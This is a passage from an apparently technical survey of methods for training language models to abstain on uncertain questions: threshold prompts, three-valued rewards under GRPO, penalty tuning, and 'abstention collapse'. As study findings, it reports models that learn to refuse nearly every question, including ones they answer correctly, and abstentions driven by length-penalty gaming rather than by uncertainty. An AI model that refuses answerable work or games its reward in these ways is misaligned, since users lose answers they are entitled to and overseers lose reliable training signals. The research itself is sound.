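Moon also tried to train OLMo 3 7B to follow the rule, using example replies instead of a reward. The training set had about 2,300 trivia questions, each shown once with a stated threshold of 0.5 and once with 0.9. The example reply gave an answer only if the model's calibrated probability was above the stated threshold. The test included thresholds the model hadn't seen.

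| Stated threshold | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | no | yes | no | no | yes |
| Questions answered | 17% | 31% | 4% | 1% | 0% |

The model should have answered most often at a threshold of 0.3, where mistakes are penalized least, but it answered about half as many questions there as at 0.5. One cause may be the training data, in which examples sometimes contained an answer at one threshold but almost never did at 0.9 (only 3.3%). Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question also undid most of the model's learned caution, raising the share of questions it answered at 0.75 from 1% to over 93%.

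Training on four thresholds, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, worked better. The model answered 64% of questions at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75, with almost no reversals, and it beat always abstaining at 0.4 and 0.6, which it hadn't seen in training. It still failed a test that Moon had fixed beforehand. When the model was given an unseen threshold, its choices matched the calibrated probabilities no better at that threshold than at a neighbouring one from training. The request for short replies again made it answer 93% of questions. This version also had 50% more training examples and only one run, so the extra thresholds may not explain all of the improvement.

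The failure isn't universal. Qwen2.5-7B, trained on just the two thresholds, scored 0.09 points per question at the unseen threshold of 0.75, up from −0.05 before training, though again in a single run. A developer who wants a model to follow a range of thresholds should probably train on many of them, vary the wording around them, and test on values and phrasings the model hasn't seen.

### Why the studies disagree

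The size and ability of the models explain some of the conflict. Moon ran four small models on a revised version of SimpleQA with the wording from the case study, and none abstained detectably more at a threshold of 0.9 than at 0.75. At least three of the four frontier models abstained more at each higher threshold. The wording was the same and the questions were similar, so the difference most likely comes from the models, although Moon could have missed a small effect with a sample of 200 questions.

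Model size can't explain RiskEval's results, which included DeepSeek-V3.2. Kumaran and colleagues tested an earlier DeepSeek model with 671 billion parameters, and it gave its own confidence and the stated threshold almost equal weight when deciding whether to answer. They stated the threshold as a percentage and told the model when to answer and when to abstain, whereas RiskEval stated a penalty in points. RiskEval also used questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which are much harder than the multiple-choice version of SimpleQA that Kumaran and colleagues used.

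Three of the studies used GPT-5-mini, so it offers the best comparison of how different wordings affect abstention. In Kalai and colleagues' rerun of SimpleQA, an instruction never to abstain cut its abstentions from 63% to 1.5%. In RiskEval, penalties of up to 100 points hardly changed its behaviour, and in *I-CALM* a penalty of 100 points had no more effect than a penalty of 1. These results suggest that the model follows a direct instruction about whether to answer much more readily than it works out a threshold from a payoff. However, *I-CALM* ran the model with minimal reasoning, which may have limited its ability to calculate the threshold.

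Wording may also help explain why the results of *I-CALM* and Moon seem to conflict. A larger credit for abstaining made a big difference in *I-CALM*, but raising the credit from 0.5 to 0.9 made none in Moon. Moon suggests that offering some credit matters more than the amount. The credits also differ greatly in scale, since Moon's 0.9 is still less than a right answer earns and *I-CALM*'s 40 is far more.

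The effect of a model's release date is hard to separate from that of its size. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the frontier models in the case study date from the second half of 2025. Moon's study is recent, but its models are small and mostly older. None of the five studies covers the generation of Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon, which may well follow stated thresholds better. A developer can test this cheaply by running the same questions at several thresholds, since the whole SimpleQA case study cost under $3,000.

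### What following a threshold requires

Moon breaks compliance into three requirements: the model must have a way to abstain, have a usable estimate of its probability of being correct, and compare that probability with t. Each requirement can fail separately and needs a different fix.

An instruction to abstain is the easiest part to supply and the easiest to overdo. In *I-CALM*, when models were simply told to say "I don't know" when they didn't know, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 70% of PopQA questions, GPT-5 mini answered 29% and Llama 3 8B answered 0.2%. A developer therefore has to tune the instruction for each model. If the model then abstains equally often at every threshold, it is probably failing to compare its confidence with the threshold t. Software can make that comparison instead, as long as the model supplies a probability. Neither change helps a model that is 90% confident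 in answers that are mostly wrong, because it needs better probability estimates, either from calibration on marked answers or from training.

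## Training with separate rewards for right, wrong and abstaining

A developer can build the scoring rule into the reward for reinforcement learning, so that the model doesn't have to read a penalty or work out a threshold. The usual choice is a three-valued reward, which has separate values for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. With GRPO, each training step works as follows:

1. The model writes several responses to one question. The prompt allows it to say "I don't know".
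2. A grader marks each response as right, wrong or abstained.
3. The software converts the marks into rewards, for example 1, −1 and 0.
4. It subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is called the advantage.
5. It adjusts the model so that responses with positive advantages become more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

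### A group of eight responses

Suppose a model gives two right answers, four wrong answers and two abstentions. The table shows the advantage of each kind of response.

| | Accuracy-only | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | +1.73 | +1.51 | +1.26 |
| Abstained | −0.58 | +0.30 | +0.70 |
| Wrong | −0.58 | −0.90 | −0.98 |

Suppose that in a group of eight responses, two are right, four are wrong and two abstain. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer −1 and an abstention 0, the average reward is (2 − 4)/8 = −0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.83. Each abstention then has an advantage of (0 + 0.25)/0.83 = 0.30. Under accuracy-only grading, an abstention would have the same advantage as a wrong answer, −0.58.

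Abstaining has a positive advantage whenever the group's average reward is below 0, which happens when the share of answers that are right is below L/(1 + L). Here the share is two in six, below the threshold of 0.5. If five of the six answers had been right, abstaining would have had an advantage of −0.71. GRPO therefore applies the threshold to the model's actual success rate on each training question, and nobody has to estimate p in advance. But to abstain sensibly on new questions, the model has to learn what distinguishes the questions it usually gets right from those it usually gets wrong.

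The method also needs varied responses to the same question. If the model never abstains on a question, training cannot reinforce abstention there, and if every response in a group is an abstention, the model learns nothing from that group.

### Adding a value for abstaining

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026; first circulated in September 2025) compares training the same models with and without a separate reward value for abstaining. It uses two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, trained on CRAG, a set of factual questions with up to 50 web pages each. The two-valued reward gave 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, which produces the same advantage values as accuracy-only grading. The three-valued reward gave 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. The table shows Llama's results on CRAG with the web pages, as percentages of all questions.

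| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 48.8 | 43.5 | 7.7 | 5.3 |
| Supervised training on correct answers | 50.7 | 49.3 | 0 | 1.4 |
| R-Tuning | 48.4 | 33.1 | 18.5 | 15.2 |
| Two-valued reward | 60.3 | 39.5 | 0.2 | 20.8 |
| Three-valued reward | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 | 37.2 |

R-Tuning is supervised training that replaces the correct answer with "I don't know" for questions the model can't answer, which here were those it got wrong in all 256 attempts. Two other reinforcement learning methods, RLHF and RLKF, had net scores of 13.1 and 18.9.

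Abstention fell to almost nothing early in training with the two-valued reward, but not with the three-valued one. The model trained with the three-valued reward gave about five fewer wrong answers than the other model for every right answer it lost. Averaged over CRAG and three other question sets, Llama's wrong answers fell from 54.1% with prompting alone to 18.8% with the three-valued reward, and its net score, which Wei and colleagues call truthfulness, rose from −16.4 to 25.6.

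The model trained with the three-valued reward rarely abstained on easy questions. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems that it hadn't trained on, it abstained on 2.7% and got 84.6% right, slightly more than with prompting alone. R-Tuning made the model abstain on 91.3% of the same problems, and it got only 2.4% right.

The models trained with the three-valued reward still abstained too little on the hardest questions, those in MuSiQue, which require combining several facts. Without web pages, Llama got 8.2% right and 16.0% wrong. Only a third of its answers were right, below the threshold of one half it had trained with, so it would have scored better by always abstaining. Qwen's net score in the same setting was also below 0.

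### Choosing the penalty

Wei and colleagues also tried rewards of −0.5 and 0.5 for abstaining. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention r, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when 2p − 1 > r, where p is the probability that the answer is right. The threshold for p is therefore (1 + r)/2.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Net score, L = 1 | Net score, L = 3 |
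|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 | 30.8 | −23.0 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 | 37.2 | −1.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 | 34.7 | 3.1 |

They conclude that a reward of 0 for abstaining is best and that 0.5 causes excessive abstention. But their truthfulness score uses a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, which matches a reward of 0. With a penalty of 3 (last column, calculated from their figures), the model that abstains most scores best. Whether a model abstains too much depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

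In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) tested a wider range of penalties, first in prompts and then in training. They told 11 frontier models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, that a wrong answer would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points, and also tested them without a penalty. Across about 70,000 responses to medical exam questions, no model ever abstained. On GPQA, GPT-4o's abstention rate rose from 5% without a penalty to 21% at a penalty of 100, but it should have abstained far more often, since at that penalty answering is rational only above 99% confidence. These models are now old, but the result agrees with RiskEval's.

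They then trained a separate copy of a small model for each penalty, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. The table shows results for Qwen3.5-4B on hard competition problems from MATH and for Qwen3-1.7B on MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions.

| Penalty in training | Threshold | MATH: answered | MATH: right among answers | Medical: answered | Medical: right among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
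| 0 | 0 | 99.9% | 88.6% | 100% | 50.1% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 93.9% | 93.3% | 53.8% | 59.3% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 91.8% | 93.4% | 21.1% | 75.5% |
| 5 | 0.83 | 87.0% | 94.0% | 7.3% | 87.0% |
| 10 | 0.91 | 65.6% | 95.8% | 0.4% | not reported |

The models roughly followed the intended thresholds. Raising the penalty from 5 to 10 on MATH lowered the share of right answers by 19.0 percentage points and the share of wrong answers by 2.5, so about 88% of the withheld answers would have been right. This is between the thresholds for the two penalties, 83% and 91%, as intended. The fit was worse when the penalty rose from 1 to 2, where about 90% of the withheld answers would have been right, although these are separate training runs and the change was small.

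To check for over-abstaining, Mohamadi and colleagues measured how accurately the model trained without a penalty answered the problems that the other models declined. It correctly answered 34% of the problems that the penalty-1 model declined and 75% of those that the penalty-10 model declined, compared with 88.5% of all problems. Both figures are below the threshold for the corresponding penalty, so declining these problems was better on average than letting the penalty-free model answer them.

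The medical model trained with a penalty of 10 answered almost nothing, but this may have been close to the best policy. The model trained with a penalty of 5 answered only the questions it was surest of, and it would still have lost points under a penalty of 10.

A third experiment used logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Moderate penalties reduced wrong answers from about 15% to a few per cent, and the models abstained much more on hard puzzles than on easy ones. With a penalty of 10, abstention on easy puzzles jumped to 97% early in training before falling back to about 10%. With a penalty of 20, the model ended up abstaining on everything, a training failure that researchers call abstention collapse. It was a failure because never answering scores 0, while the model trained with a penalty of 10 would have scored 0.56 points per puzzle under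 a penalty of 20.

Comparing the penalty for wrong answers with the model's starting accuracy gives a designer a rough warning that the model may learn to answer or abstain on nearly everything. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on GSM8K, where 70% of its answers were right before training. At that accuracy, answering everything breaks even when the penalty is 0.70/0.30, or about 2.3. The trained model behaved almost as if it were equally likely to solve every problem. With a penalty 1.25 times the break-even value, it still answered 94% of problems. With a penalty four times the break-even value, it abstained on at least 99%, including every problem that the starting model had solved in all eight attempts.

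Some researchers instead vary the reward for abstaining by question. *TIAR* (2026) objects that rewards of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer fix the threshold at 0.5. Its reward for abstaining is 1 when every answer in the group is wrong, 0 when half are right and −1 when all are right. But answering earns an average of −1, 0 and 1 in the same cases, so abstaining still earns more than answering only when fewer than half the answers are right. The method strengthens the incentives on either side of the threshold but leaves the threshold at 0.5.

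*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which studies models that search the web, sets the reward for abstaining on each question according to the model's estimated chance of answering correctly. It adjusts this reward during training if the model abstains too much or too little. This may help prevent collapse, but the confidence threshold for answering then depends on the model's ability as well as the harm from mistakes.

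### Combining models with different penalties

Training a separate model for each penalty takes a lot of compute, so Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a single model on MATH with five penalties from 0 to 10 and stated the penalty in each prompt. Its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points across the penalties, compared with 34 for the separate models. A model trained with a fixed penalty of 3.6, the average of the five, did slightly better.

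With separate models, a developer can query the most cautious one first and move to a less cautious one only if the first abstains. On MATH, this cascade gave the following results, as percentages of all problems.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Average number of queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, no penalty | 88.5 | 11.4 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Cascade from penalty 10 down to 1 | 88.5 | 6.9 | 4.6 | 1.53 |
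| Same cascade, ending with the penalty-free model | 90.0 | 10.0 | 0.1 | 1.58 |
| Majority vote of 16 responses, no penalty | 91.1 | 8.9 | 0.1 | 16 |

Stopping at a penalty of 1 gives as many right answers as the penalty-free model alone, with about 40% fewer wrong ones. If the penalty-free model is added at the end, it answers another 4.5% of problems but gets only about a third of them right. Adding it therefore lowers the score if a wrong answer subtracts as much as a right answer adds.

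Asking one model again whenever it abstains takes fewer resources. With up to 64 attempts, the penalty-1 model's accuracy on the logic puzzles rose from 77.5% to 92.5%, while its wrong answers rose from about 3% to 7%. Roughly four in five of the additional answers were right, well above the threshold of one half. With a higher threshold, repeated asking could undo much of the caution the developer trained into the model.

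### A starting model that sometimes abstains

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) show that two models can respond differently to the same reward. They trained Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen-3-4B on MedMCQA, with a reward of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and various values for abstaining. Each cell gives the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

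| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 45 / 49 / 7 | 65 / 27 / 7 |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

Granite was right slightly less than half the time when it had to answer, and it switched from answering nearly everything to abstaining on most questions as the threshold reached 0.5. When the reward for abstaining was 0.3, it abstained on everything and earned 0.30 points per question. The version trained with an abstention reward of 0 would have earned 0.32 on the same scale, so answering selectively offered little extra reward.

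Qwen kept answering more, but training didn't always help it. With a reward of 0 for abstaining, its accuracy fell by almost 10 points and it made no fewer mistakes. With a reward of 0.3, its rates of right and wrong answers each fell by about 17 points, so the answers it stopped giving were right about half the time. Withholding them makes sense with a threshold of 0.65, but not with one below 0.5. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

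On MATH, where the model has to write out an answer, Granite abstained on 0.03% of problems before training. At that rate, only about one in 400 groups of eight responses contains an abstention. Reinforcement learning raised Granite's accuracy from 46% to 66% but did not teach it to abstain.

Jha and colleagues therefore tried two kinds of supervised training before reinforcement learning. In one, they replaced a random 30% of the correct answers with "I don't know". In the other, based on R-Tuning, they did the same to the answers for questions the model had got wrong. Both taught the model to abstain on MATH. It got 35% right and 26% wrong after the random version, and 21% right and 34% wrong after the R-Tuning version.

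Jha and colleagues say the random version made half as many mistakes as the untrained model, while its accuracy fell by about 10 points. Compared with reinforcement learning alone, however, it gave 8 points fewer wrong answers and 31 points fewer right ones. The reward for abstaining was also lower with supervised training (−0.5) than without it (−0.25), but this should have led to fewer abstentions. Jha and colleagues attribute the R-Tuning version's poor result to supervised training, after which around 60% of responses were "I don't know", too many for reinforcement learning to correct. They suggest limiting "I don't know" examples to 20–30% of the data.

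A designer can first measure how often the model abstains when the prompt allows it. If it abstains on several per cent of questions, reinforcement learning has abstentions to reward. If it almost never abstains, a better prompt may be enough to change that, and a small amount of supervised training is the next thing to try.

### Labelling questions that have no answer

So far, the grader has treated every question as answerable. If the training data also includes questions with a missing fact or a false premise, a designer can label them and reward abstaining only there. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, did this with Qwen2.5-3B. They first gave it supervised training on 4,600 examples, then used GRPO on the problems from *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, about 30% of them unanswerable. Apart from a point for correct formatting, the rewards were:

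| | Right answer | Wrong answer | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable question | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Unanswerable question | – | 0 | 0.3, plus 0.7 for correctly saying what is missing |

The extra 0.7 makes an abstention more useful, since a user who learns which fact is missing can supply it. But on an answerable question, this reward scores abstaining lower than a wrong answer. The model should therefore abstain when it suspects the question has no answer, and guess when it thinks there is an answer but doesn't know it.

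The larger the penalty for abstaining wrongly, the more strongly the model must suspect that a question is unanswerable before it should abstain. Suppose the model would solve an answerable question half the time and would correctly identify the missing fact in an unanswerable one 80% of the time. Abstaining then has the higher expected reward when the chance that the question is unanswerable is above 0.37 with no penalty, 0.54 with a penalty of 0.5, and 0.64 with a penalty of 1. Liang and colleagues trained a version with each penalty and tested them on about 2,900 questions.

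| | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 0.5 | Penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable: right | 48.8% | 46.1% | 57.1% | 57.2% |
| Answerable: abstained | 18.8% | 36.2% | 22.8% | 20.4% |
| Unanswerable: abstained | 9.4% | 82.4% | 63.9% | 68.1% |
| Unanswerable: abstained and said what was missing | 0.6% | 63.8% | 50.4% | 55.1% |

Without a penalty, the model abstained on more than a third of the answerable questions. A penalty of 0.5 removed most of the increase in abstention, but the model failed to abstain on more of the unanswerable questions. A penalty of 1 did slightly better than 0.5 on all four measures. Given the incentives, a larger penalty should also reduce abstention on unanswerable questions, so the difference may be variation between training runs.

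Without unanswerable questions in the training data, the model abstained on only 4.4% of those in the test, though it got 67.5% of the answerable ones right. Without the initial supervised training, it still learned to abstain on 65.1% of unanswerable questions, but its responses identified what was missing on only 8.5%. Reinforcement learning could teach abstention here because the starting model already abstained on 9.4% of unanswerable questions, so more than half of all groups of eight responses would contain an abstention.

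A developer can also label questions by whether the model knows the answer. Wei and colleagues gave full marks for abstaining on questions that the model had failed in all 256 attempts before training. This raised the net score with the two-valued reward from 20.8 to 27.4, but lowered it with the three-valued reward from 37.2 to 32.7. Fixed labels go out of date as the model learns, which they think explains the drop. The ordinary three-valued reward avoids this problem because it compares new responses at every step.

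### The grader

The grader affects abstention because it determines how often the model appears to be right. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, but the grader marks only half of its right answers as right because the others use different wording. The model then appears to be right 40% of the time, so with a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, it earns more by abstaining. Wei and colleagues saw an extreme case when they replaced a language-model grader with simple rules. The trained model answered almost nothing correctly, got 3.6% wrong, and abstained on the rest.

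Grading rules can mark right answers wrong even in mathematics, where answers are easier to check. In Mohamadi and colleagues' MATH experiment, between 10% and 21% of the answers marked wrong differed from the reference only in notation. A designer should therefore read a sample of the answers marked wrong before raising the penalty. A grader that accepts wrong answers has the opposite effect, making guessing look safer than it is. Liang and colleagues chose a strict model to grade explanations of what was missing, so that vague explanations would be less likely to earn the reward.

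Rewards for format and length can also teach a model to abstain for the wrong reason. On the logic puzzles, a response that was malformed or ran past the length limit was penalized 1.5 times as much as a wrong answer. Before training, about 90% of responses to hard puzzles hit the limit, so answering "I don't know" was also a way to stay within it. In 59% of the 44 abstentions that Mohamadi and colleagues examined, the model gave reasons such as the problem taking too long. On one puzzle that the penalty-free model always solved, the penalty-10 model abstained 72% of the time. A longer limit, or a separate label for running out of space, would help distinguish abstentions caused by the limit from those caused by a lack of ability.

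### Abstaining partway through reasoning

Under the stopping rule of Davidov and colleagues, a model stops and abstains when the expected reward for continuing falls below r, the reward for abstaining. A finished answer earns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, so the expected reward is the probability, given the text so far, that the final answer will be right. With r = 0.3, the model would continue at a probability of 0.6 and stop if a bad step lowered it to 0.2.

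The add-on network that estimates this probability takes the model's activations as input. To train it, the researchers had the model make many attempts and labelled every point in each attempt by whether the final answer was right. The language model itself doesn't change, so this training can't make it collapse into abstaining. A developer can choose a probability cut-off that produces a given abstention rate on a separate set of questions. In their tests, the rate on new questions was within 1.2 percentage points of the target on average.

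If the probabilities are exact, the rule scores at least as well on average as always answering or always abstaining. It can still do worse than a single check later in the reasoning, because an attempt that looks hopeless sometimes recovers.

On olympiad problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B got 43% right when it answered everything. When it abstained on 90% of the problems, 91% of its remaining answers were right, compared with 75% for the best alternative method. On GSM8K, abstaining on 10% of problems raised the accuracy of the remaining answers from about 88% to 92%. About half of the GSM8K attempts it stopped would have ended in a right answer, so stopping them makes sense only if the fallback, or the computing time saved, is worth at least as much as the right answers lost.

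## Why penalty training can end in refusing everything

A model trained with a penalty for wrong answers can end up abstaining on every question, including those it almost always gets right. This is called abstention collapse, and it happened to the logic-puzzle model trained with a penalty of 20. Someone who knew the penalty and their odds of being right would skip only the questions where those odds were below the threshold. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains how collapse can happen even when answering some of the questions would earn more reward than abstaining on all of them.

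### When answering loses on average

The model can collapse into refusing everything only if answering every training question would lose points overall, which happens when its average accuracy is below the threshold. Che and colleagues' main experiment used a penalty of 4.5, which puts the threshold at 0.82. The scores below are calculated from the approximate accuracies they measured.

| | Share of questions | Right when answered | Expected score for answering |
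|---|---|---|---|
| Hard questions | 80% | 23% | −3.2 |
| Easy questions | 20% | 95% | +0.7 |
| All questions | 100% | 37% | −2.4 |

The best policy is to answer only the easy questions, which earns about 0.15 points per question overall. But the model uses the same parameters to decide whether to answer each question, so until it can tell easy questions from hard ones, a training step that makes it abstain on the hard ones also makes it abstain on the easy ones. Che and colleagues prove that a model with an independent setting for every question would not end up refusing everything. With a weak KL anchor, it would settle close to the threshold rule.

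The proof of collapse also assumes that the internal signal separating easy questions from hard ones has a limited range, such as a score between 0 and 1. The model can then separate them only by giving the signal a very large weight, and this weight grows slowly.

### How the reward and the anchor fade together

Let a be the chance that the model answers a given question, and let v be the log-odds of answering, ln(a/(1 − a)). When a is 0.5, v is 0, and as a approaches 0, v falls without limit. For one question, the training signal on v is

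a(1 − a) × [p(1 + L) − L − β(v − v₀)].

Here, p(1 + L) − L is the expected score for answering, and β(v − v₀) is the pull of the KL anchor, where β is the anchor's strength and v₀ is the value of v before training. The signal is the product of the chance of answering, the chance of abstaining, and the difference between the expected score and the anchor's pull.

The factor a(1 − a) shrinks towards 0 as the model stops answering. This makes the reward's pull fade, since a model that never answers gets no reward for the answers it would have got right. But the same factor also multiplies the pull of the anchor, which developers include to keep the model near its starting behaviour. The table shows both pulls, which are towards answering, on an easy question with p = 0.95, L = 4.5 and β = 0.01, for a model that initially answered 88% of the time.

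| Chance of answering (a) | a(1 − a) | Pull of the reward | Pull of the anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.005 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.007 | 0.0007 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.00007 | 0.00001 |

The anchor can't rule out total abstention either, because the KL divergence reaches only a finite maximum there. For a model that starts by answering 88% of questions, that maximum is ln(1/0.12), or about 2.1. With β at 0.01, the anchor therefore subtracts only about 0.02 points per question from a policy of always abstaining, while that policy avoids an average loss of about 2.1 points on the question mix above. The anchor would outweigh this only if β were above about 1, and Che and colleagues give a typical range of 0.001 to 0.05.

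The average reward would rise during training only because the model answers less, but a developer could mistake the rise for learning. Under the conditions of the proof, the average reward starts below 0 and approaches 0 roughly in inverse proportion to the number of training steps, so a reward of −0.2 after 100 steps would become about −0.02 after 1,000.

### Ten training steps

Che and colleagues tested this in three runs on Qwen2.5-1.5B and one on Qwen2.5-7B, with training questions from TriviaQA and PopQA. Each response had to begin with one symbol for answering or another for refusing, so the researchers could read the exact chance of answering from the model's output probabilities. They tracked this chance on a separate set of 500 questions that the model knew well.

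A control run used the same questions and random draws but removed the reward signal from the hard questions. The table shows the median chance of answering the well-known questions.

| | Start | Step 10 | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, penalty on all questions | 1.00 | below 0.01 | below 0.0001 |
| 1.5B, control | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 7B, penalty on all questions | 0.56 | about 0.0001 | 1.00 |
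| 7B, control | 0.56 | 0.93 | 1.00 |

The smaller model could still answer correctly when forced to. The researchers made it answer each of the 500 questions 256 times, and between 94% and 97% of its answers were right throughout training. In the control, the hard questions carried no reward and the model kept answering the easy ones, which shows that the hard questions caused the collapse. In the collapsed runs, the reward gradient on a fixed batch of questions was 0 by the end of training, compared with 108 in the control, and the anchor's gradient had almost vanished too.

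The 7B model stayed collapsed for roughly 6,000 steps, then recovered between steps 6,310 and 7,943. Its average chance of answering was only 0.65 at the end, so it had not recovered on many of the questions. The recovery fits the theory, which says the model can recover once it gives enough weight to the signal that separates easy questions from hard ones. But there was only one run, and stopping it at step 5,000 would have left a model that refused nearly everything.

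### Where the explanation applies

These are strong results for a narrow setting. The researchers built the question mix so that answering would lose on average, and they tested one family of models on short factual questions. They didn't test free-form refusals, such as an "I don't know" at the end of a chain of reasoning. The proof covers a simplified model and leaves out several features of ordinary training software. Abstention has collapsed in other experiments with free-form responses, but perhaps not always for this reason. If a model's chance of being right exceeds the threshold on very few questions, refusing nearly everything is close to the best policy.

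TruthRL's three-valued reward reduced wrong answers without making the model refuse everything. Che and colleagues give two main reasons. The penalty for a wrong answer was 1, which GRPO does not distort in the way described below, and answering the training questions, which came with web pages, may not have lost points on average. The published figures support the second reason. Before training, about 53% of the answers TruthRL's Llama model gave with web pages were right, just above the 50% needed to break even.

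Many models would have met the condition for collapse on harder questions. When Artificial Analysis launched AA-Omniscience in 2025, at least 33 of the more than 36 models tested gave more wrong answers than right ones. Che and colleagues conclude that training these models on such questions with a penalty of 1 would at first push them towards abstaining, provided their refusals depend on a sharp confidence threshold. The best models have improved since, but their answers can still lose points on average if the penalty is high. Claude Fable 5.1, with 68% right and 22% wrong, would lose points overall at any penalty above about 3.

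### How GRPO can erase the penalty

When answers become rare, GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation removes the penalty the designer chose. Suppose a group of eight responses contains one answer and seven abstentions.

| The one answer | Reward | Group average | Standard deviation | Advantage of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | 0.125 | 0.33 | +2.65 |
| Wrong, L = 1 | −1 | −0.125 | 0.33 | −2.65 |
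| Wrong, L = 9 | −9 | −1.125 | 2.98 | −2.65 |

A wrong answer has an advantage of −√7 whatever the penalty, because a larger penalty increases the standard deviation in proportion. A right answer has an advantage of +√7, so the average push towards answering is proportional to 2p − 1. This push is positive whenever p is above 0.5, even if the designer set L = 9 to get a threshold of 0.9. With p = 0.7 and L = 9, answering loses 2 points on average, but GRPO still makes the model more likely to answer.

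The penalty stops affecting whether training favours abstaining only when groups average less than about one answer each. For a question with p between 0.5 and the intended threshold, training favours answering when answers are that rare and abstaining when they are more common, so the chance of answering can settle at around one in eight for groups of eight. The group size then determines how often the model abstains on that question. Che and colleagues confirmed that the penalty can lose its effect by training a small decision layer on a frozen Qwen model, with penalties of 1, 4 and 9.

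Subtracting the average without dividing preserves the effect of the penalty's size. In the same group, a wrong answer then has an advantage of −0.875 when L is 1 and −7.875 when L is 9. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) gives a separate reason to drop the division, because dividing pushes models that predict probabilities towards overconfidence.

### When the model never abstains

Penalties can also fail in the opposite direction. Suppose all the responses in a group are answers, and the designer uses the scale on which a right answer earns 1 − t, a wrong one −t and an abstention 0. If a share s of the answers is right, the average reward is

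s(1 − t) − (1 − s)t = s − t.

Subtracting the group's mean reward leaves 1 − s for a right answer and −s for a wrong one, so t cancels. With two right answers out of eight, the advantages are 0.75 and −0.25 at every threshold, the same as under accuracy-only grading. If right and wrong answers instead earn 1 and −L, both advantages are 1 + L times larger, but dividing by the standard deviation removes that difference. Training with the penalty can teach the model to abstain only if at least one response in the group abstains.

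*Knowing When to Quit: Diagnosing and Training LLMs to Abort Futile Reasoning* (2026) found that its starting models never refused. The researchers therefore copied every failed attempt, turned the copy into a refusal, gave it the reward for refusing and added it to the training batch with the original. This supplies the missing abstentions without a separate round of supervised training. It also adds an abstention for each failure on questions the model usually gets right, so developers should check that it doesn't cause too many refusals there.

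In *UCPO*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two models on the same mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and at least 0.5 for abstaining. Llama 3.1 8B came to abstain on 100% of the training problems, while Qwen3-8B, which is much better at mathematics, stayed near 0%. Zeng and colleagues count both results as failures, but when abstaining earns 0.5, answering earns more on average if the chance of being right is above 50%. Qwen was right about 75% of the time on the test problems, so answering was the better choice under this reward for most of them.

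### KARL and the "abstention trap"

*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an "abstention trap" early in training. Of the response groups that affect abstention, the most common kind contained only wrong answers and abstentions. In such a group, any reward that ranks abstaining above a wrong answer gives abstaining a positive advantage. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, with rewards of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. With 64 questions per training step, the model soon abstained on everything. With 128 or 256, its accuracy fell early on, but it kept answering some questions. Before training, about 41% of its answers were right, so this training set met Che and colleagues' condition for collapse.

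KARL changes the reward according to whether the group contains a right answer:

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one right answer in the group | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| No right answer in the group | – | −1 | 1 |

In the first half of training, KARL uses this reward for half of the questions and grades the others only on accuracy, which gives the model time to improve its answers. In the second half, it uses this reward for every question. The table gives Llama's results on Natural Questions as percentages, with scores calculated for two penalties.

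| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score, L = 1 | Score, L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 38.7 | 55.3 | 6.0 | −16.6 | −127.2 |
| Accuracy-only reward | 56.3 | 43.7 | 0 | 12.6 | −74.8 |
| Three-valued reward | 34.9 | 11.5 | 53.6 | 23.4 | 0.4 |
| KARL | 42.7 | 16.7 | 40.6 | 26.0 | −7.4 |

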